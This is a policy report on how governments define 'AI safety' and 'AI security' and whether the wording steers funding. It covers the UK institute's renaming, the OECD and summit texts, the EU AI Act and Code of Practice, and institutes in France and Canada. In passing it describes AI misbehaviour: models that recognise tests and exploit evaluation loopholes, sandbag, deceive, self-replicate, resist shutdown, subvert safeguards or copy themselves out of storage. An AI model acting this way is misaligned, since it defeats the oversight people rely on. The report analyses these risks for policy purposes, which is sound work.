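# How governments use the phrases "AI safety" and "AI security", and whether the wording directs money

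## What "safety" and "security" can mean in a policy document

Governments use the phrases "AI safety" and "AI security" in strategies, laws and the founding documents of agencies to name the harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that they want to prevent. Neither phrase has an agreed definition. One government may use them to refer to AI models escaping human control, another to criminals using models to write malware, and a third to hiring programs that discriminate against women. The wording matters to the extent that it affects how officials hire staff and spend public money, and how much it does is an open question.

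The British and Indian governments have linked the phrase "AI safety" to different concerns. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the AI Security Institute, or AISI) reported testing whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, or act on their own in ways that people would find hard to control. It also tested whether users could get round the models' safeguards (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and that fair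 access to computing power and data is also essential. A British and an Indian official could therefore agree that AI safety needs more money when the British official wants a testing laboratory and the Indian official wants cheaper computers.

### Four kinds of risk

Comparing policy documents requires terms with fixed meanings, because the official terms change. The four terms in the table are this report's own categories, not those of any government or standards body. The example is a hospital that uses an AI model to read X-rays and draft letters.

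| Kind of risk | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System risk | Harm that arises from an AI system's own behaviour, such as malfunction, pursuit of unintended goals or escape from human control | The model takes a flaw in the image for a tumour |
| Misuse | Harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool | A clerk has the model draft false medical reports for an insurance fraud |
| Attack on AI | Harm to an AI system, its data or its infrastructure by an adversary | An intruder plants false images in the training data, or steals patient records |
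| Social harm | Harm from the ordinary use of AI, such as discrimination, lost jobs, false information or dependence on foreign suppliers | The model works as intended, and the hospital cuts its junior radiologists or can no longer leave its foreign supplier |

The most serious system risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is easier to picture with an agent, which acts without step-by-step instructions, than with an AI that reads X-rays. An agent that runs a hospital's beds and rotas, for example, might work around the staff's attempts to switch it off.

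Bias is hard to classify. A model that misses more tumours in women than in men is, in one sense, malfunctioning, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) counts bias as a failure of safety. This report puts it under social harm because two of the founding international texts, both discussed below, list bias and safety separately.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". Malicious use is misuse, and malfunctions, which include both unreliability and loss of control, correspond to system risk. Despite the similar name, "systemic risks" are social harms, namely effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The report has no category for attacks on AI. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition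 dropped them to concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The phrase "AI safety" in the title therefore covered fewer harms in 2026 than it had a year earlier.

### Unintended harm and harm by an adversary

Engineers who write in English usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. Lin and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations.

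Lin and colleagues explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has garbled the text. The checksum is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect forgery, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares only with Bob. A forger, unlike noise, adapts to the defence, so the two problems call for different tools and, usually, different experts. Lin and colleagues expect clear definitions of the two terms to help funding agencies decide where money should go, but they do not test this.

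Misuse is hard to classify as either safety or security. A fraudster who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards has attacked it, and Lin and colleagues treat that as a security matter. If the model has no safeguards and simply does what the fraudster asks, the intent is still hostile, but nobody has attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations, so their definition of AI security does not obviously apply. They point out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report had put malicious use under safety.

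The distinction is even harder to maintain when the model itself acts like an adversary. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. No outsider intends harm, so this is a safety problem by the definitions above, but a test that the model can recognise fails for the same reason the checksum fails against the forger. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, goes further and plans for AI agents that attack the computers hosting them. It proposes remedies from computer security: narrow permissions for agents, models of how an attack would run, and formal proofs that a system cannot perform certain dangerous actions. The standards it proposes under the heading "AI security"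 explicitly cover unintentional failures as well as attacks. A grant for AI security in this sense could therefore pay for work on loss of control, while a grant that used Lin and colleagues' definition would mostly not.

"AI security" also has a meaning that neither definition captures. Gekker and colleagues note that some people use the term for protecting AI systems from cyber threats, and others for the implications of advanced AI for national security. The experts they consulted ranked a standard vocabulary ninth among the field's most cost-effective priorities, which suggests that practitioners find the confusion a nuisance but not the main obstacle.

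Specialists in safety-critical engineering, the discipline behind aircraft and power plants, object to how the AI field uses the word "safety". According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), definitions of safety in AI seldom overlap with the engineering sense, which is about protecting human lives, the environment and critical assets. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes AI researchers who use "safety" to mean preventing accidents from those who use it to mean alignment, the effort to steer AI systems toward human goals and values. It argues that alignment is not enough to make a system safe. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it also has a practical effect, because a ministry that hires "safety" staff may get either a specialist in accident analysis or a specialist in alignment, and they will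 run different tests.

### Languages that divide the ground differently

This discussion assumes English, which has separate words for safety and security. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Chinese *anquan* (安全) each cover both. Writers in these languages can add a phrase to mark the difference, but the grammar does not require them to.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal to Chinese computer scientists and engineers, opens with the example of the British institute's change of name. English readers saw a shift from safety to security, but the usual Chinese translation of both words is *anquan*. Chinese engineers have long used *anquan* for AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and the functional safety of machines, which can make a risk-review meeting or an index of standards ambiguous. The paper recommends a separate term for security, *anbaoxing*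 (安保性). Translators into English have to choose between the two meanings. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of word patterns in American, European and Chinese policy texts, has a table that lists 196 occurrences of *anquan* and translates it only as "safety". Another translator could have chosen "security", which would have given English readers a different impression of Chinese policy.

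French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but they do not correspond neatly to "safety" and "security". *Sûreté* means preventing accidents in the nuclear industry, but protection against hijackers and bombs at an airport. Translation can also hide a shared word. Two public institutes, one French and one Canadian, both have *sécurité* in their French names, but AISI's web page *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives their English names as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (France) and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (Canada). Anyone who compares countries by the English word alone will sometimes be measuring a translator's choice, so the harms that a document lists are better evidence of its meaning than its title.

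### How the phrases entered government texts

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's 36 members at the time, mostly rich democracies, adopted it in May 2019 along with six other countries (infoDOCKET, *Forty-Two Countries Adopt New OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*). One of its five principles is titled "Robustness, security and safety". Under this principle, AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A separate clause lists privacy, digital security, safety and bias as different risks. The text defines "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "safety" or "security".

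Ministers revised the OECD principles in May 2024, after chatbots had become common, but still left both words undefined. They changed "unreasonable safety risk" to "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", which avoids deciding which risks are which. They also added a provision on system risk without changing the principle's title. Under this provision, there should be ways to override, repair or decommission a system that threatens undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

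The summit at Bletchley Park in England took place between the two versions, in November 2023. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed on a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. They attributed these risks to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which are misuse and system risk in the terms used here. They discussed fairness, bias and privacy in an earlier paragraph as separate important matters, and did not mention the theft of models or the poisoning of training data. Of the international texts of the period, this one comes nearest to a definition of AI safety, and the governments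 that signed it had very different ideas at home.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India did not sign, nor did any of the African or Latin American participants at Bletchley. The signatories praised the new AI safety institutes and said they aimed to link them in a network. They used "AI safety" throughout without defining it. The Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published as the main text, calls for "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity". It lists inclusivity as a separate aim from safety, whereas Vaishnaw later tied the two together.

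The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. A UK government press release that month, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. The membership did not change, and in July 2026 AISI listed the same ten members as the press release: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute, which has also changed its name, hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which it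 belongs, announced that it would keep taking part and would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Araujo and colleagues describe a "first wave" of three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, that have technical staff, a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and no regulatory powers. Such institutes cannot forbid the release of a model, and they depend largely on companies to grant them access.

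The institutes' main activity is evaluation. Testers set a model tasks, such as a step in a cyberattack, and see how far it gets. Ideally, officials or the company have decided in advance what action a given result will lead to. The institutes also do research, help write standards and cooperate with each other. Araujo and colleagues found that by late 2024 only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. Although its name still contained the word "safety" at the time, most of its four tests concerned misuse, and one concerned system risk.

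Critics they cite complain that the institutes neglect fairness and bias, duplicate the work of standards bodies and are too close to industry. The complaint about neglect fits some institutes better than others. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* contrasts Britain's deliberate focus on "frontier harms" with the Japanese institute's scope, which includes social impact, data governance and content. The EU's AI Office has a safety unit that does the work of an institute, but unlike the institutes, the office also enforces the EU's AI Act.

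### Strategies, laws, charters and budgets

Official texts differ in how binding they are. A strategy states a government's intentions, and a later government can ignore it. A law creates duties that courts or regulators can enforce, and normally only further legislation can remove them. Among international texts, an OECD Decision binds the members that do not abstain, whereas an OECD Recommendation, the form that the AI principles take, expresses a political commitment but is not legally binding. The Bletchley and Seoul texts are also statements of intent.

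A charter is the text that sets an agency's purpose and powers. It may be a law, an order, a ministerial statement or just a published mission, and its durability depends on which form it takes. The American institute was based on a presidential order, and Digital Watch warned before Donald Trump's return to office that this left its directives open to political change.

A budget authorizes spending, usually for a year or a few years at a time. It can leave a strategy unfunded or fund work that no strategy mentions. Ministers can replace "safety" with "security" in a strategy quickly and at no cost, so the change is weak evidence about priorities unless the charter or the budget also changes.

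## How a definition could direct money and staff, and why it might not

After a minister renames an institute, lawyers, budget officials, recruiters and outside researchers have to work with the new wording. If a word in a charter affects who gets paid to study topics such as models that resist being switched off, it probably does so through these people.

### From a charter to a research grant

An agency's charter limits what it may study, but how strictly it does so depends on where the wording appears. In *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, a briefing for the US Congress, Schwartz (2019) explains that American officials who wilfully spend money on a purpose Congress has not funded risk a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both. Instructions in the committee report that accompanies a spending law do not bind an agency unless the law incorporates them, though an agency that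 ignores them may anger the people who set its next budget.

Next, budget officials need a description of what the money is for, and the charter supplies one, so an institute for "AI security" requests money for security work. A manager there who wants to study biased hiring programs has to explain why the work belongs, while a colleague who tests models for hacking skills does not. Having to justify the work may matter more than any outright ban.

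Job adverts and tests follow from the budget. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) makes a similar argument about the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Most of these frameworks require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape control, but not when it discriminates. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and that evaluations shape which research is fundable. They found that among 69,290 papers at ten conferences, the share on AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. They did not collect data on grants, so the link to funding is their inference.

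Researchers outside government may then adapt their proposals. The economist Kyle Myers has studied how much this happens in medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets aside $2–3 million at a time for narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant pays. The journal article behind these figures, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), adds that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue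 them. If AI researchers are similar, a call for "AI security" proposals will mostly reward people who already work on security, and tempt others to redescribe their existing work.

Finally, groups concerned with harms outside the definition may lose their place in official bodies. NIST opened the American institute's original consortium to "all organizations interested in AI safety" that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, turned its focus to innovation and adoption, and called for new members. A civil rights group could argue that discrimination is a safety problem, but its place in a consortium focused on adoption is less obvious. African critics of the focus on frontier AI have a similar worry that whole countries will be left out.

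### When Congress changed both the words and the money

The history of American gun violence research makes it possible to separate, at least partly, the effect of words from the effect of money. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control". This clause, the Dickey Amendment, did not mention research. But in the report that accompanied the same law, Congress earmarked $2.6 million for the study of brain injuries, the same amount the CDC had reportedly spent on gun research the year before.

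CDC officials later told government auditors that they had read the clause as a ban on advocacy, not on research. According to Schwartz, they said they had cut back because the agency had lost the equivalent of its spending on gun research and had learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued. The NIH, which later came under the same clause, kept a broad programme on violence prevention that included firearm safety.

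Publications on gun violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012, according to Congressional Digest's *Pros & Cons of Gun Violence Research* (2020). In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC could do such research but provided no money for it. In December 2019 it approved $25 million, split between the CDC and the NIH, and left the amendment in place. The money therefore seems to have mattered more than the words, though the words probably had some effect because CDC managers could tell from them which subject would get them into trouble.

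An agency's purpose also affected what research it funded. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, went on funding gun research while the health agencies held back. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* that 57% of the studies health agencies funded dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those the justice institute funded. Moving AI research from a science ministry to a security ministry could likewise change what researchers study without changing total funding.

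### Money that follows events

On the rival account, politicians choose words to suit the politics of the day, while funding responds to incidents, new capabilities and lobbying. A government may also rename an institute to describe work the institute already does. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name AI Security Institute "better reflects" the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

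The clearest example of funding rising after an incident comes from biology. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that US funding for biodefence research grew by billions of dollars after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn. New capabilities can also change what a term means. Gekker and colleagues treat the arrival of large language models as a main reason the meaning of "AI security" has widened.

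*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies lobbied the US government when it requested comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI urged a plan that would "strengthen American national security", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. If officials adopt both the companies' language and their spending proposals, the language has not caused the spending.

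An institute can drop "safety" from its name and still keep political support. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the renamed American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

Still, incidents may determine how much money arrives while charters affect how officials divide it. The attacks of 2001 explain why biodefence money grew, but not why the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a research funder with an existing medical mission, distributed much of it. Leaving the harm undefined can also have consequences. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that US policymakers never settled which harm AI security should prevent, so controlling computing power, which was originally a stand-in for danger,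 became the goal. The paper says this favours the companies that own the infrastructure.

### What happens when officials call something a security matter

Securitisation theory, from the study of international relations, gives a reason to expect the word "security" to have more effect than most labels. Its proponents hold that a subject becomes a security issue only when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, and an audience agrees that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. They call this a speech act because saying the words is itself an action, as it is when someone makes a bet or a promise.

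E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a beginner's textbook, gives the example of François Hollande, the French president during the Paris attacks of November 2015. He declared that France was at war, called the Islamic State group a threat to the whole world, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The securitisation would have failed if the audience had rejected this. Some scholars object that a single speech explains too little, and describe securitisation as a long negotiation between many speakers and audiences.

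Applied to AI, the theory predicts that harms officials present as security threats will attract more money and attention than equally serious harms they don't present that way. It also predicts more exceptional measures, less open debate, and a larger role for police, intelligence and defence staff. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, interpreted the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards defence. A new name alone would not confirm the theory, because the audience also has to accept that the harm is a security threat, and special measures have to follow. The theory is vague about what form those measures take, which *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* tries to explain by differences between American, European and Chinese institutions.

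For system risk, the effect of securitisation depends largely on what officials name as the threat. Ortega (2025), who works at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, counts loss of control among the threats to national security in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. The paper proposes that companies prepare a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier model and report incidents to a government agency afterwards. But if officials name the threat as a rival country building better AI, the special measure may be to exempt developers from rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warns that this way of thinking creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Securitisation could therefore bring more money for research on loss of control, or fewer checks on the companies whose models might cause it.

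### Arguments over which word to use

Critics of the term "AI security" fear that it leaves out bias and rights. In February 2025, shortly after the British name change, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts understood "AI security" as protection from outside attack, while some people included biased decisions and deepfakes in "AI safety". An official who adopts the narrower term can drop work on problems such as bias and deepfakes without announcing a cut.

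Chris Sestito, the head of the security company HiddenLayer, replied that rigid boundaries could backfire, and that efforts so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, another security company, said that British work to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material seemed to be continuing. That example does little to answer the critics. Such material is a crime and fits easily under "security", but a biased hiring program may not.

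*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, argues that AI companies and safety organisations use the word "safety" and other terms from safety engineering without following its methods. In safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a technology. Engineers then have to show, in a document called a safety case, that a particular system in a particular use stays within that limit. At the strictest of four standard levels, equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West contrast this with companies' claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and don't define catastrophe.

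If Khlaaf and West are right, a government that funds "AI safety" may buy general tests of what models can do, even though it needs to know whether a specific targeting system fails too often. They add that the looser meaning of "safety" made it easier for JD Vance, the US vice president, to dismiss safety as "hand-wringing" while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

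Defenders of the institutes can answer that nobody has failure statistics for loss of control, and that research has to begin before anyone can set a threshold. Khlaaf and West consider such risks speculative, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, which weakens that objection. Khlaaf and West's demand for numerical limits is still reasonable for AI used in a hospital or a weapon, where engineers can specify the use.

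A practical argument for focusing on "security" is that officials can improve it sooner than safety, by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data protection law. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, would prefer governments to pursue both safety and security, but notes that safety rules can take years of consultation, as the EU's AI Act did. Enforcing existing law helps with stolen data and hacked models, but much less with system risk, because a law against intruders does not cover a model that pursues an unintended goal on its own. Yadav also warns that a security focus may create trade barriers, and cites Western calls to ban the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, even though users can run it on their own computers.

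People who worry mainly about loss of control object to broad definitions, because a fixed budget that has to cover bias, jobs, fraud and reliability may leave little for system risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to philosophers who feared that superintelligent machines would escape control, so on this view the broader meanings depart from the original one. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) notes that the theme of the international summits changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It attributes these changes and the institutes' new names to separate causes, but says they all move away from checking models for catastrophic risk before release.

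There is little evidence that a broad definition takes money from work on system risk. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. But they used a narrow definition of safety that put most work on bias under ethics, so a broad definition cannot explain the low number. Another 1,159 of the papers were about the inner workings of models or alignment training, and much of that work is also relevant to system risk. A broad definition might even increase the budget by winning support from ministries that would never pay for research on loss of control alone.

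### How to tell whether the name made a difference

The two accounts lead to different expectations about an institute that changes its name from "safety" to "security".

| What to check | If wording directs money | If wording follows politics or existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Spending shifts after the new name, at the next budget or call for grants | Spending shifts before the new name, or not at all |
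| Harms that only the old definition covered, such as bias | Staff, tests and grants decline | Little work existed to cut, or it declines at other institutes too |
| Harms that both definitions cover, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks | The new name makes no difference | Work grows after an incident or a new capability |
| Loss of control | Work declines if the new charter omits it, and continues if the charter keeps it | Work follows evidence about new models, whatever the charter contains |
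| Similar institutes that kept their names | They do not show the same shift | They show much the same shift |

British officials' statements supported both accounts. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", while his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech" (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The institute had earlier invited grant applications on such social harms (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*), so research on them could lose funding.

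Comparing an institute before and after a renaming is much harder when the government changes at the same time. New ministers can replace the name, the director and the budget together, and it is then easy to credit the name with all the effects. This problem applies to early 2025. Donald Trump returned to office in January, and within a few weeks Vance had called for less AI regulation, Britain had renamed its institute, and the American institute faced heavy staff cuts (Fortune (2025)). Britain had no election that winter, but its closest ally had a new president with different views on AI.

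Comparing a renamed institute with similar ones removes part of the problem. Suppose the renamed institute cuts its spending on bias research by 40%, while institutes that keep their names cut theirs by 30%. The new name could explain the difference of about 10 percentage points, but so could a new minister who disliked such research. An institute that changed its name under the same government would be better evidence, as would one that kept its name under a new government. Grants awarded before the change may run for years, so an early comparison can miss an effect, while a later one also picks up the effects of new models, incidents and elections.

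## The wording in the European Union, France, Canada and Australia

The European Union has written its view of AI risk into law, while France, Canada and Australia have set theirs out mainly in the remits of small institutes. None of those three institutes has changed its name, so they could serve as a comparison group for the renamed British and American ones. However, they started from different definitions, and one opened before its government had decided which risks the institute would test for.

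### Two meanings of safety in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines 70 terms, but not "safety" or "security". EU lawmakers instead used two narrower terms, which have little in common.

The first, "safety component", follows EU product law, which covers goods such as lifts, toys and machinery. It means a part that protects people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. If a lift uses AI to keep its doors from closing on a passenger, that software is a safety component. The Act can then class it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

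The second term, "systemic risk", applies to general-purpose AI models. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Examples in *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. The term is therefore broader than in the International AI Safety Report, where "systemic risks" are only social harms.

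| | Safety component | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the term applies to | A part of a product or of an AI system | The most capable general-purpose AI models |
| Harm | Injury or damage to property | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Example | Door software fails and a lift injures a passenger | A model helps someone make a biological weapon, or resists being shut down |
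| Kind of risk | System risk, in the sense of malfunction | Misuse, system risk and social harm |
| When the main duties start | August 2028 for AI built into products | August 2025 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, and it advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A feature that makes loss of control more likely can therefore bring a model under the stricter rules.

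### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with systemic risk, and assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter names four risks:

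- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse. This is mainly misuse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is system risk.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids. This is misuse.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. This is misuse that can lead to social harm.

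CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must always assess these four risks. They must also consider risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and much else, but for these, each company first determines whether its model poses a systemic risk. The Code therefore covers social harm, but gives a weaker guarantee that anyone will test for it.

The Code lists several possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. A company that signs the Code must describe how loss of control could happen and then test its model. The tests must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The company must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin in case safeguards fail or the model subverts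 them. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean withholding or withdrawing the model. The company sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release.

The weak point is that the company proposes its own limit for acceptable risk, which Khlaaf and West would leave society to decide. But the Code at least requires the company to justify that limit to a regulator.

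The Code has separate commitments for "safety mitigations" and "security mitigations". Safety mitigations govern how the model behaves and who may use it, while security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. This differs from the usual distinction between accidents and enemies, because safety mitigations must also hold up against users who try to break them. The Code counts AI models themselves among the possible "insider threats", and gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's storage. A company that spends money preventing this would be working on loss of control under the heading of security.

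### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

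The amendments left the duties on systemic risk in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. They added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

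As a result, companies have to assess whether a frontier model could escape control about three years before they have to meet the high-risk rules for AI in a lift. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of the amendments, attributes the extra burden on companies to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. The definitions do not explain why the frontier-model rules come first. A legal definition of harm may have little effect until someone has written the standards and staffed the offices that apply it.

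The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of "safety component" because they feared the old one would cover too much. A part now has a safety function only if the company that provides it intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. For example, an AI system that decides on which floor an empty lift should wait would normally fall outside the definition. But the lawmakers kept the alternative test, under which a part also counts if its failure would endanger people or property. The change may therefore be smaller than it looks, because a company can't escape the rules just by describing a dangerous part as a convenience.

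### France's institute for evaluation and *sécurité*

France launched the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. It is a joint programme of four existing bodies and is not a separate legal entity. Its members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise lead it jointly.

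*Sécurité* suits both sides of this arrangement because cybersecurity officials can read it as protection from attackers and testing engineers can read it as a product working safely. But the usual English translation, "security", suggests a narrower remit than INESIA has. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, stressed in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA "does not address only the security challenges of AI".

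Le Voyer said INESIA differs from other AI safety institutes because it works within the AI Act and covers all the systems the Act regulates, including ones that are neither generative nor advanced. INESIA is tasked with developing tests for the Act's requirements on matters such as reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. Of the four kinds of risk, these requirements mostly concern malfunction and attacks on AI. Le Voyer also mentioned work on risks from advanced systems, but did not single out loss of control. The French government gave a broader political purpose in *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presenting INESIA as a way to create *confiance*, or trust.

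INESIA also depends on the EU's timetable. The requirements Le Voyer listed apply to high-risk systems, so the omnibus has postponed the date when companies must start meeting them.

*Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) describes this as typical of France, which has spread responsibility for AI across existing bodies instead of centralising it. This arrangement limits how much INESIA's name could affect jobs and budgets. If a later government dropped *sécurité* from the name, the cybersecurity agency and the testing laboratory would still have their own staff and duties.

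### Canada named its institute before it chose the risks

Canada launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024. The Government of Canada's English press release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), gives misuse as the main example of risk, including disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. It also quotes the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, calling the new body the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". This may be a translation of the French name, which uses *sécurité*, and nobody seems to have treated the discrepancy as important.

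The Canadian AI Safety Institute says its goal is "to advance the science of AI safety" so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. One group of its examples is synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, which is misuse. The other is systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight", which is system risk and comes close to loss of control. Neither group includes bias or lost jobs.

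At the launch, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that the government was still working out which kinds of risk the institute would test for. Commentary in Tech Policy Press questioned whether it would give priority to the most serious risks of future systems. Parliament had received a budget for the institute before the launch, so a detailed definition of safety cannot have determined the total, though it could still have affected how the institute divided the money. The government assigned one stream of research to outside scientists, who study "critical AI safety questions", and another to the National Research Council, which works on government priorities such as cybersecurity.

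The institute kept its name and general purpose in 2026. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), a database entry from July, describes a body that evaluates advanced models for safety risks, develops testing methods and contributes to international coordination.

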